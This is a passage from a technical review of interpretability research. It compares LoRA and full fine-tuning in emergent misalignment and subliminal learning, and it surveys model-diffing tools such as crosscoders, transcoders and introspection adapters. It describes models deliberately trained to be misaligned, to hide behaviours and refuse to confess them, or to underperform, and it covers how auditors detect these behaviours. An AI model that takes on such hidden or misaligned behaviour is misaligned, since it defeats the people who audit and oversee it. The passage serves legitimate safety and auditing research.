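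A higher rank also lets training get further at the same learning rate, so they repeated the two extreme ranks at other learning rates. The rates below are for coherent prose. For full fine-tuning, I calculated them from the published counts:

| Method | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 15.8% |
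| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 19.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 8.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 3.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 1.7% |
| Full | 0.000003 | 0.159 | 3.1% |
| Full | 0.00001 | 0.178 | 1.6% |
| Full | 0.00002 | 0.202 | 1.1% |

At the lowest learning rate, the order of the ranks reverses. The rank-1 model learned nothing, while 8.1% of the rank-64 model's prose was misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would be worse at every learning rate, and they now attribute the trend across ranks to rank and learning rate together. In the LoRA rows, misalignment rises and then falls as the training loss goes down, which may mean that a partly learned task produces the most misalignment. The rank-32 model doesn't fit this pattern, because 6.6% of its prose was misaligned even though its loss was no higher than 0.144.

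The table also helps separate the effect of the tuning method from the effect of how well the model learned its task. Full fine-tuning at a loss of 0.178 gave 1.6% misaligned prose, while rank-1 LoRA at almost the same loss gave 19.6%. The losses are only roughly comparable, because the two training scripts gave somewhat different losses even for the same LoRA settings, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. The methods are closer at the lowest learning rate, where full fine-tuning gave 3.1%, within the range of the LoRA results. That figure comes from only six misaligned answers, compared with two from its control.

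The effect of rank didn't appear in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, where the misalignment rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. But Drake and Eberstadt tried only one learning rate at each size. Since changing the learning rate could reverse the effect of rank at 32B, these results don't show that rank never matters in smaller models.

### Towards the direction or away from it

Drake and Eberstadt also measured whether each method moved the model's activations towards misalignment. They took the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones, in layers 49 to 53, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $\hat P$. They then measured how far training had shifted the average activation on a fixed set of texts, and compared the two:

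$$\Delta = \bar h_{\text{adapted}} - \bar h_{\text{parent}}, \qquad \cos(\Delta, \hat P) = \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat P}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

A positive cosine means that training moved the model towards the misaligned direction. They first used the same answers that had defined $\hat P$, then an independent set of 200 answers that the original instruct model had given to other questions. These are the results for the instruct model:

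| Method | Original texts | Independent texts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the original texts, LoRA moves the model towards $\hat P$ and full fine-tuning moves it away. On the independent texts, every method moves it away, though the methods keep the same order, so the difference in sign depends partly on the texts. In the base model, the signs differ on both sets, and the independent texts gave +0.12 for LoRA and −0.18 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on safe code moved the model away from $\hat P$ about as much as full fine-tuning on insecure code did, so this movement isn't a response to insecure code.

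All of these cosines are modest. Two random directions in this model's 5,120-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude, so +0.17 is well above chance. But it accounts for only 3% of the squared length of the shift LoRA produced, and the rest lies in other directions.

The weight updates provide a second measurement. For the matrices that write to the residual stream, Drake and Eberstadt calculated how much of the update $\Delta W$ lies along $\hat P$, relative to chance:

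$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat P^\top \Delta W \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 / d}$$

Here $d = 5120$ is the width of the stream, $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the update, and an update that is no larger along $\hat P$ than along the average direction scores 1. In the instruct model, LoRA on insecure code scored 3.68 and full fine-tuning scored 1.43. On safe code the scores were 1.71 and 1.45, so only the combination of LoRA and insecure code stands out. Even 3.68 is a slight concentration, because a rank-32 update with 32 equally strong directions, one of them exactly along $\hat P$, would score 160.

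Using $\hat P$ is also circular, because it came from LoRA models trained on this same insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt therefore built another direction from the original instruct model alone, by prompting it to be evil or ethical and subtracting the average activations. They predicted that LoRA's update would concentrate along this direction too, but no model scored above 1.49. Yet adding this direction to the original instruct model produced misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, while adding $\hat P$ at the same strength produced none in 800. So LoRA's update is concentrated along a direction taken from similar LoRA models, and not along the one that more effectively causes misalignment in the original model. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also found problems with a weight-based signature of misalignment. It tracked LoRA weights through repeated rounds of harmful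 and harmless training, and abrupt turns in the weights did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

The best evidence that $\hat P$ matters under LoRA comes from Drake and Eberstadt, who removed it during training and then evaluated the model with nothing removed. Over three seeds, this lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 5% to between 0.75% and 1.62%. Removing a random direction instead left the rate between 4.4% and 6.0%.

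### Bad medical advice misaligns the model either way

With other training data, the two methods differ much less. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same models on bad medical advice, with one seed. The base model gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time after LoRA and 21.3% after full fine-tuning. For the instruct model, the rates were 25.1% and 22.1%. After training on good medical advice, the rate was 1% or less under both methods. The insecure-code result therefore does not mean that full fine-tuning is safe.

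In the fully fine-tuned medical model, removing the model's own misaligned direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code models did not reduce them. This seems to contradict Soligo's success with sibling models. However, the code direction came from LoRA models and the medical one from a fully fine-tuned model, so the failure could be due to the training data or the fine-tuning method.

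The geometry suggests that differences between the directions come from the data rather than the fine-tuning method. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from all four harmful datasets after rescaling the activations, so that directions in which all text varies a lot would not dominate. The most similar pair was code and medical advice, with a cosine of 0.27, although the two came from different methods. The directions from the three advice datasets, all produced by full fine-tuning, had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.12 with one another. For comparison, code directions from different seeds had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Rescaling lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04, so some of the convergence in studies that use plain cosines may come from directions that are prominent in any text.

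Drake and Eberstadt also tried to prevent the misalignment by subtracting the medical direction from the activations throughout full fine-tuning. At the stronger of two settings, this raised the rate of misaligned answers from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7B model, averaged over three seeds, while subtracting a random direction lowered it. Their explanation is that the model learns to add the direction back during training, and the extra amount remains once the subtraction stops. Nadaf's intervention reduced misalignment, probably because it removed the whole component, however large, so adding more during training would have had no effect.

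### The capacity account and its rivals

Drake and Eberstadt propose that the outcome depends on how far the training task is from the model's existing misaligned behaviour, and on how much capacity the method has to learn something new. In their account, writing insecure code is far from that behaviour. A low-rank update has little capacity to learn a dedicated solution, so it uses the misaligned persona, which also reduces the training loss. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the task without the persona. Bad medical advice is so close to general misbehaviour that training on it produces general misbehaviour under either method.

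They tested part of this by shifting the activations along $\hat P$ and measuring the change in loss on the training data. In the original instruct model, moving towards $\hat P$ reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had a slope near zero. After full fine-tuning, the slope for $\hat P$ was −0.004, as expected if the model had found another solution. Checkpoints from the full fine-tuning run also fit this explanation. Misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75%, even at step 11, when the model still answered mostly in prose, so the model did not pick up the persona early and lose it later.

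However, the slope for safe code was −0.37, about 70% as steep, and training on safe code caused almost no misalignment. A shortcut that is nearly as useful for the harmless task doesn't explain much of the difference between the tasks. The notion of distance is also weak, as Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge, because their direct measurement of it barely separates medical advice from code. And since rank 64 could produce more misalignment than rank 1 at the lowest learning rate, they now define capacity within LoRA as a combination of rank and how far training has gone, which fits the results but makes the account harder to refute.

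Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler explanation, that full fine-tuning changes the weights too much, by adding a penalty on the distance from the original weights. Misaligned answers stayed between 0.12 and 1.12%, so they conclude that the size of the update isn't responsible. But under the two strongest penalties the model didn't learn to write insecure code, so it had no harmful skill that could generalize. Only the weakest penalty, under which the model learned a little of that skill, tests the explanation.

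The contrast between code and medical advice could instead come from the form of the task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful versions of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) in each of three subjects. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Betley's questions ask for open-ended answers in prose, which is much closer to giving medical advice than to writing code. This would explain why medical advice has such a strong effect without invoking a persona. It doesn't explain why sports advice led to only 6.4% misaligned answers under full fine-tuning, or why the training method matters for code, since Askin and colleagues used only LoRA for their language models.

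Full fine-tuning might also have misaligned the model in a way that the eight questions don't reveal. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which several interventions hid misalignment from general evaluations but left it intact on prompts that resembled the training data. A model with more capacity could have learned to misbehave only in coding conversations. It would then score close to zero on all eight questions, because none of them mentions code. Researchers could test this by asking the fully fine-tuned model similar questions in the middle of a programming task.

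### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, a related phenomenon, also differs between the two methods. A teacher model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers acquires the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this with a single direction. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

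They also gave teachers a steering vector instead of an instruction, then trained students with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the student's shift and the teacher's vector was above 0.5 under LoRA and above 0.3 under full fine-tuning. The same mechanism therefore operates under both methods, though apparently more weakly under full fine-tuning. But the LoRA students trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the fully fine-tuned students for three epochs at 0.00001, which could account for some or all of the difference.

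Blank and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on three models in the original set-up, where the teacher only has an instruction, and the trait did not transfer in any of them. They suggest that the student still learns the vector, but too weakly to affect its behaviour. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, and they trained LoRA students at many ranks. When the trait was a preference for wolves, students named wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles.

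Emergent misalignment shows a similar rise and fall when the learning rate varies as well as the rank. In both cases, too little training has no effect, and the unwanted behaviour is strongest in the middle. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depended on the context. The rank-32 students named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but the same weights did so only 12.9% of the time with an empty system prompt.

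## Comparing two versions of a model directly

A behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning may come from an old feature that the model now uses differently, or from a feature that the base model never had. Reusing the base model's dictionary can't show which, because it contains only old features. Training a second dictionary on the adapted model doesn't reliably distinguish these cases either, because two dictionaries differ somewhat even when they are trained on the same model. Model diffing studies what changed inside a model between two versions by analysing both together. Its best-known tool is the crosscoder, a single feature dictionary for two models, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024.

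### How a crosscoder works

To train a crosscoder, researchers run a base model and its chat version on the same text and record both activations at the same layer and token. One encoder takes the pair and gives each feature $j$ a single strength:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then reconstruct the two activations from the same strengths, each with its own directions:

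$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a concept exists only in the chat model, adding it to the base reconstruction doesn't help, so the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero. The original training loss covers both models:

$$L = \tfrac12 \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert + \tfrac12 \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}} \rVert + \mu \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

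The last term is the L1 penalty, with weight $\mu$, which keeps the number of active features small.

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They label each feature by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)} + 1\right)$$

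A feature is base-only if $\Delta_j$ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Here are four invented features:

| Length in base | Length in chat | Calculation | $\Delta_j$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | ½ (0.1/1.0 + 1) | 0.55 | Shared |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | ½ (0.5/1.0 + 1) | 0.75 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | ½ (0.9/1.0 + 1) | 0.95 | Chat-only |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | ½ (−0.95/1.0 + 1) | 0.025 | Base-only |

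The labels "chat-only" and "shared" are approximate. A chat-only feature can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. The measure also compares only the lengths of the two directions, so two equally long directions at right angles would count as shared. In one of the two crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, only 61% of the shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions. For the rest, a probe or steering vector along the base direction might not work as well in the chat model.

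### Old concepts that look new

The crosscoder with the L1 penalty labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them were not specific to the chat model. There are two ways the penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only.

Minder and colleagues call the first Complete Shrinkage. The penalty grows with the length of each direction, so a direction shrinks to zero if it would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 0.5 to the chat activation and 0.4 to the base activation, and the penalty weight is 0.4. If we use squared error for simplicity, training sets the length $a$ of each reconstructed contribution to minimize $\frac12(0.5 - a)^2 + 0.4a$ for the chat model and $\frac12(0.4 - a)^2 + 0.4a$ for the base model. The resulting lengths are 0.1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The true lengths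 would give $\Delta_j = 0.6$, which would classify the concept as shared, but the fitted lengths give 1.0. The concept therefore appears to be new in the chat model, although it is 80% as strong in the base model.

The second, Latent Decoupling, happens when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If the concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models, the penalty for one shared feature is $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$, before multiplying by $\mu$. The penalty for two separate features is $1 \times (1 + 0) + 1 \times (0 + 1) = 2$. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared version.

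Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of this kind, in which the base-only and chat-only directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two features mostly fired in different contexts. These pairs suggest that the chat model kept an old direction but uses it in new situations, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. It would be wrong to count the chat-only feature in such a pair as a new concept.

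### Checking a feature against the activations

To find out which chat-only features are real, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. They take a feature's chat direction and its strengths on many tokens, and find the number $\beta$ by which to multiply them so that they best match some target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \right\rVert^2$$

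They do this once for each model and divide the base result by the chat result. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

The target for detecting shrinkage is whatever the other features fail to reconstruct. In the example above, the fitted chat contribution has length 0.1. The part left over is 0.5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, so the best multipliers are 5 and 4. Their ratio, 0.8, equals the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model. The target for detecting decoupling is the reconstruction itself, because when decoupling occurs, other features have already put the concept into the base reconstruction.

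Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 features failed this test, and those most affected by the two problems were the hardest to interpret. The same problems appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in a Gemma crosscoder that Kissane's group trained independently. How many features fail depends on how strict the test is. In Kissane's crosscoder, only 17.7% of the chat-only features were indistinguishable from typical shared ones on the second ratio.

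### Counting features instead of charging for length

Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK fixes this. For a batch of $n$ tokens, training keeps the $n \times k$ largest values of $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ and sets the other feature strengths to zero. With $k = 100$, an average of 100 features remain active per token. Training no longer penalizes the length of the directions, which removes the pressure to shrink a useful base direction to zero. Splitting a concept into two features also uses two of the available places, so training favours a single shared feature.

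| Label | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Both crosscoders were trained on the same layer of the same two models and had about the same number of active features per token, so changing the training loss alone reduced the number of chat-only features by a factor of 24. Anyone who reports how many new features fine-tuning created should say which loss the crosscoder used.

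The count of 134 is probably too low. Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_j$, most of which have values below 0.9. More of these features passed Latent Scaling than did the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK also favours shared features when places are scarce. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, which is more than a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model.

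To test whether the labels matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of a set $S$ of features to the base activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then measured the KL divergence, or how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, between this hybrid and the real chat model. With either crosscoder, replacing all the features removed 59% of the divergence over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. However, $\Delta_j$ picked out the features that mattered only in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where the half of the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_j$ removed 50% of the divergence on those early tokens and the other half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lowest $\Delta_j$ removed slightly more than the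 half with the highest. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead fixed most of this problem.

Many of the chat-only features that survive have clear meanings. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes, and a third when the user states something false. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with the harmful-instructions feature and asked how to make cheese, it began by refusing on safety grounds. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on these tokens alone brought the output at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did. Comparing a base model and a chat model on text without the template could therefore miss much of the difference.

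Even a feature that passes every test may not represent a new concept. The crosscoder computes a single activation strength for both models, so it can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now activates on different inputs. Minder and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

### A dictionary of differences

A crosscoder has to describe everything in both models, even though little differs between them. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) instead trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. In the same kind of test, its reconstruction of the difference recovered 88% of the gap between the hybrid and the real chat model, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also recovered 60% when used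 alone, so the crosscoder missed as much of the behaviour as it captured. The two shares can add up to more than 100% because later layers don't respond to the two parts independently.

With only 2,304 features, the new dictionary still recovered 82%, so size alone doesn't explain its advantage. The test does favour it, though, because it was trained to reconstruct the same quantity that the test adds to the base activation. Since it represents only differences, it can't show by itself whether a change uses old directions or new ones. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, which trained dictionaries on the same kind of difference, had this problem. Dumas and colleagues avoided it by applying Latent Scaling to the features afterwards.

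### Describing only what changed in the MLPs

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model a change in computation instead of a change in activations. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates an MLP, taking the same input and predicting its output. Hu and colleagues leave the base model's MLP in place and train a transcoder $T$ beside it to supply only what fine-tuning changed:

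$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}_{\text{adapted}}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h') + T(h')$$

The result resembles a model with inserted adapters, but its purpose is to describe an existing fine-tune. Attention and the embeddings come from the adapted model, and only $T$ is trainable. The training loss penalizes differences from the adapted model's outputs and activations, as well as feature strength.

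They applied the method to two reasoning models and their bases. One pair was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which Tsatsos also used for probes. The table shows how often each model's preferred next token differed from the distilled model's:

| Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Distilled model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, plus transcoders with 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
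| The same, plus transcoders with 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| Distilled model with the base MLPs, fine-tuned to match | 8.5% |

Transcoders that imitate a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200 active features, so the change from fine-tuning is much simpler to describe than the MLP itself. This is consistent with fine-tuning making shallow edits. The features used to describe the change all belong to it by construction, so they don't need to be labelled by length and there is no risk of Latent Decoupling.

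But a feature that belongs to the difference may not be new. Hu and colleagues note that it may represent new computation or just an old output that the MLP now writes in a slightly rotated or rescaled direction. Rotation is plausible here because Tsatsos found that distillation turned most directions in this pair of models by 30° to 35°. If an MLP still computed the same thing but wrote it along a rotated direction, the transcoder would have to correct the MLP's output on ordinary text, and the corrections would look like general-language features. This may be why a language model that sorted the features by the text they fire on put 48% under general language, 37% under technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and only 9% under behaviour typical of reasoning models.

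Hu and colleagues then traced the distilled model's tendency to write "Wait" and reconsider to two groups of features, which together make up about 2.5% of the total. One group promotes hesitation words, and the other fires at fixed positions in the prompt template. Removing both groups from the transcoders cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Adding both groups to the distilled model with the base model's MLPs brought the rate back to 5.5, while adding only one gave 0.2 or 1.5, depending on the group.

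The drop in "wait" is unsurprising, because Hu and colleagues chose the first group for promoting words like "wait". The effect on accuracy is more informative. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Hu and colleagues also found no sign that the features feeding "Wait" check the answer first. These features depend mostly on the base model's representations, so fine-tuning seems to have added a new response to something the base model already computed. It is unknown whether the base model's part of the computation involves any checking.

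### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Chat and reasoning models differ from their base models in thousands of ways, and nobody has a list of those differences to check a diffing tool against. Researchers therefore often test these tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have one known peculiarity. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that many of these organisms are surprisingly easy to decode.

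Their method needs no dictionary. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and average the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret this average difference, they insert it into a prompt that makes the model name the word closest to it, and they also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions. One of the fine-tuned models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. The words closest to its difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and with the difference added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced "cat coffee".

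To measure how much the differences reveal, they gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, let it send up to five prompts to the models, and asked what each of 33 organisms had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the organisms, while the best agent without the differences did so for 39% with 50 prompts. This is a low standard, since an agent only has to recognize, for example, that a model trained on harmful medical advice had something to do with medicine. At a much stricter standard, the figures were 30% and 1%.

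Minder, Slocum and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake baking" all the time, whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\, h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\, \bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

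Replacing the direction of the constant shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them, so the shift was useful for the training documents and harmful elsewhere, as overfitting predicts. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing other directions also raised it.

The traces depend heavily on how narrow the data is. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The traces weakened partly because the models learned less. Llama 3.2 1B, where the traces disappeared fastest, also learned the false facts less well. Learning declined much less in the other two models, so weaker learning can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary chat training left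 few or no detectable traces, and training on a broader specialist domain left some. A tool that works well on a narrowly fine-tuned model organism may therefore fail on a commercial fine-tune.

A constant shift also adds the same amount, $w \cdot \bar\delta$, to every score of a probe with weights $w$, so the old threshold is in the wrong place. Mixing ordinary text into the training data might therefore also keep old thresholds usable. An easy test would be to apply a base-model probe to organisms trained with and without the added text.

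### A crosscoder for narrow fine-tunes

A standard crosscoder does badly on the same organisms. A narrow fine-tune changes the activations too little to affect the reconstruction error much, so nearly all the active features go to what the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a second loss that only these features can reduce:

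$$L_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

The two matrices are the decoders, and $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved features. Part of the training text consists of the two models' answers to the same kinds of prompts. These answers reveal differences that random web text might not.

For each of ten organisms, Kassem and colleagues took the three features whose lengths differed most between the models. They counted a success if steering with one of these features, together with the texts on which it fired most, revealed the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, an earlier variant with designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. For one of the BatchTopK versions, the paper lists five successes but counts four. The researchers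 knew which behaviour they were looking for, which makes success easier to find. They counted the cat-loving model as a success, although steering had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

They also applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a control that most studies of fine-tuning lack. They measured relative length by dividing the length of one model's direction by the sum of both models' lengths, so 0.5 means equal lengths. In the identical copies, all the reserved features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with them revealed nothing.

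The values for real fine-tunes are not much larger. In a version trained without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature had a value of 0.525, which Kassem and colleagues describe as comparable to their main results. This means one direction is about 11% longer than the other, compared with about 2% in the control. Such a feature would have $\Delta_j \approx 0.55$, which counts as shared under the cut-offs for Gemma. The method can therefore rank features by how much they changed, but its top features aren't specific to one model in the way a chat-only feature is supposed to be.

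Steering supports this reading. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. When Kassem and colleagues added the feature's direction to this original model's activations, it agreed with the false claim. Adding the directions for emergent misalignment also made the original models misbehave. The original models' later layers can evidently use these directions, even though the models don't normally activate them.

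The score of ten out of ten is less impressive given how readable these organisms are. They come from the same four families that Minder, Slocum and colleagues studied. Kassem and colleagues had a language model grade Delta-Crosscoder's outputs, then compared the grades with the best ones the earlier study reported for the average difference. Delta-Crosscoder did about as well on three of the four families and worse on the cat-loving model. The comparison is rough because the agent in the earlier study could also question the models. A harder test would use organisms trained on mixed data, where the average difference stops working.

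### One reading tool for many fine-tunes

Crosscoders and transcoders need new training for each pair of models. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make a tool that works on any fine-tune of the same base. Despite its name, an introspection adapter is a set of LoRA weights. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one LoRA update $A$ across all of these models to make each describe its own behaviour when asked:

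$$L(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

$M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the update that gave it behaviour $i$, $x$ is a question about unusual behaviour and $y$ is the correct description. Another round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

This tests whether a reading tool can be reused, since $A$ stays fixed while the model underneath it changes. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them, $A$ correctly described the behaviour at least once for 50 models. An investigating agent identified the behaviour 59% of the time with $A$ and 53% of the time with the next best tool. Whatever $A$ relies on must therefore be similar across many fine-tunes of this base. It also seems simple, because in a smaller model, a rank-1 update in a single layer did 69% as well as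 a rank-16 update in all layers.

The 59% leaves out the tool's main weakness, its wrong descriptions, because the agent could make ten guesses for each model and needed only one to be right. Shenoy and colleagues report that the tool often wrongly reports behaviours from its training set, especially when they apply it to the original model. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models trained to underperform, but also in 15.8% of its answers about similar models that weren't.

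It is also better at describing behaviours added by fine-tuning than behaviours the base model already had. For two hidden behaviours, its descriptions were correct 22% and 26% of the time when a later fine-tune had added the behaviour, and 8% and 10% of the time when the behaviour was already in the model from which Shenoy and colleagues built all the training copies. If it reports no hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model, that is therefore weak evidence that the base model has none.

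### Whether LoRA would change the comparison

None of these studies tested whether its tool gives different results for LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data. The crosscoder and transcoder studies examined chat and reasoning models that companies had released. Kassem and colleagues group their model organisms by behaviour and model family, not by which parameters were trainable. Minder, Slocum and colleagues do the same in their main results. Shenoy and colleagues used LoRA for all the models in their training set, and AuditBench varies the data and the training objective.

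The tuning method can determine whether a transcoder finds a difference between two models. If LoRA adapts only attention matrices, the adapted model's MLPs are identical to the base model's, so the transcoder has no difference to learn. Most of the effect of such an update can still pass through the MLPs, as Zuo and colleagues found, because they receive different inputs. A crosscoder on the residual stream would register that effect, which a transcoder would miss. If a transcoder finds no difference, the MLPs' weights did not change, but their outputs may have.

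Blank and colleagues' imperfectly matched comparison in subliminal learning suggests that the constant shift produced by narrow training may also be weaker under full fine-tuning. A more direct test could use Goat-7B (LoRA) and FLoat-7B (full fine-tuning), the matched pair from the entity-tracking study. Researchers could train one BatchTopK crosscoder with a separate decoder for the base model and each adapted model, then count the features specific to each. Adding a fourth decoder for a second LoRA run with a different random seed would show how many model-specific features appear between two runs of the same method.

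## What an interpretability claim should be required to show

Before testing whether a finding survives fine-tuning, researchers have to decide which changes it should survive. An explanation that failed after every small update would be of little use to anyone who maintains a model, but one that never failed would be no better, because it couldn't depend on what the model had learned. Repeating a LoRA run with a new random seed shows how much two runs of one method differ, but not how much difference an explanation should tolerate.

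### Two older requirements

Researchers first debated this for attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs, for example by scoring how much each pixel contributed to the label "bird". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed that such methods should satisfy implementation invariance. This means that a method should give identical scores for two functionally equivalent networks, which produce the same output for every input, however different their weights are. The scores should match because attribution assigns credit to inputs, and each input has the same effect on the output in both networks.

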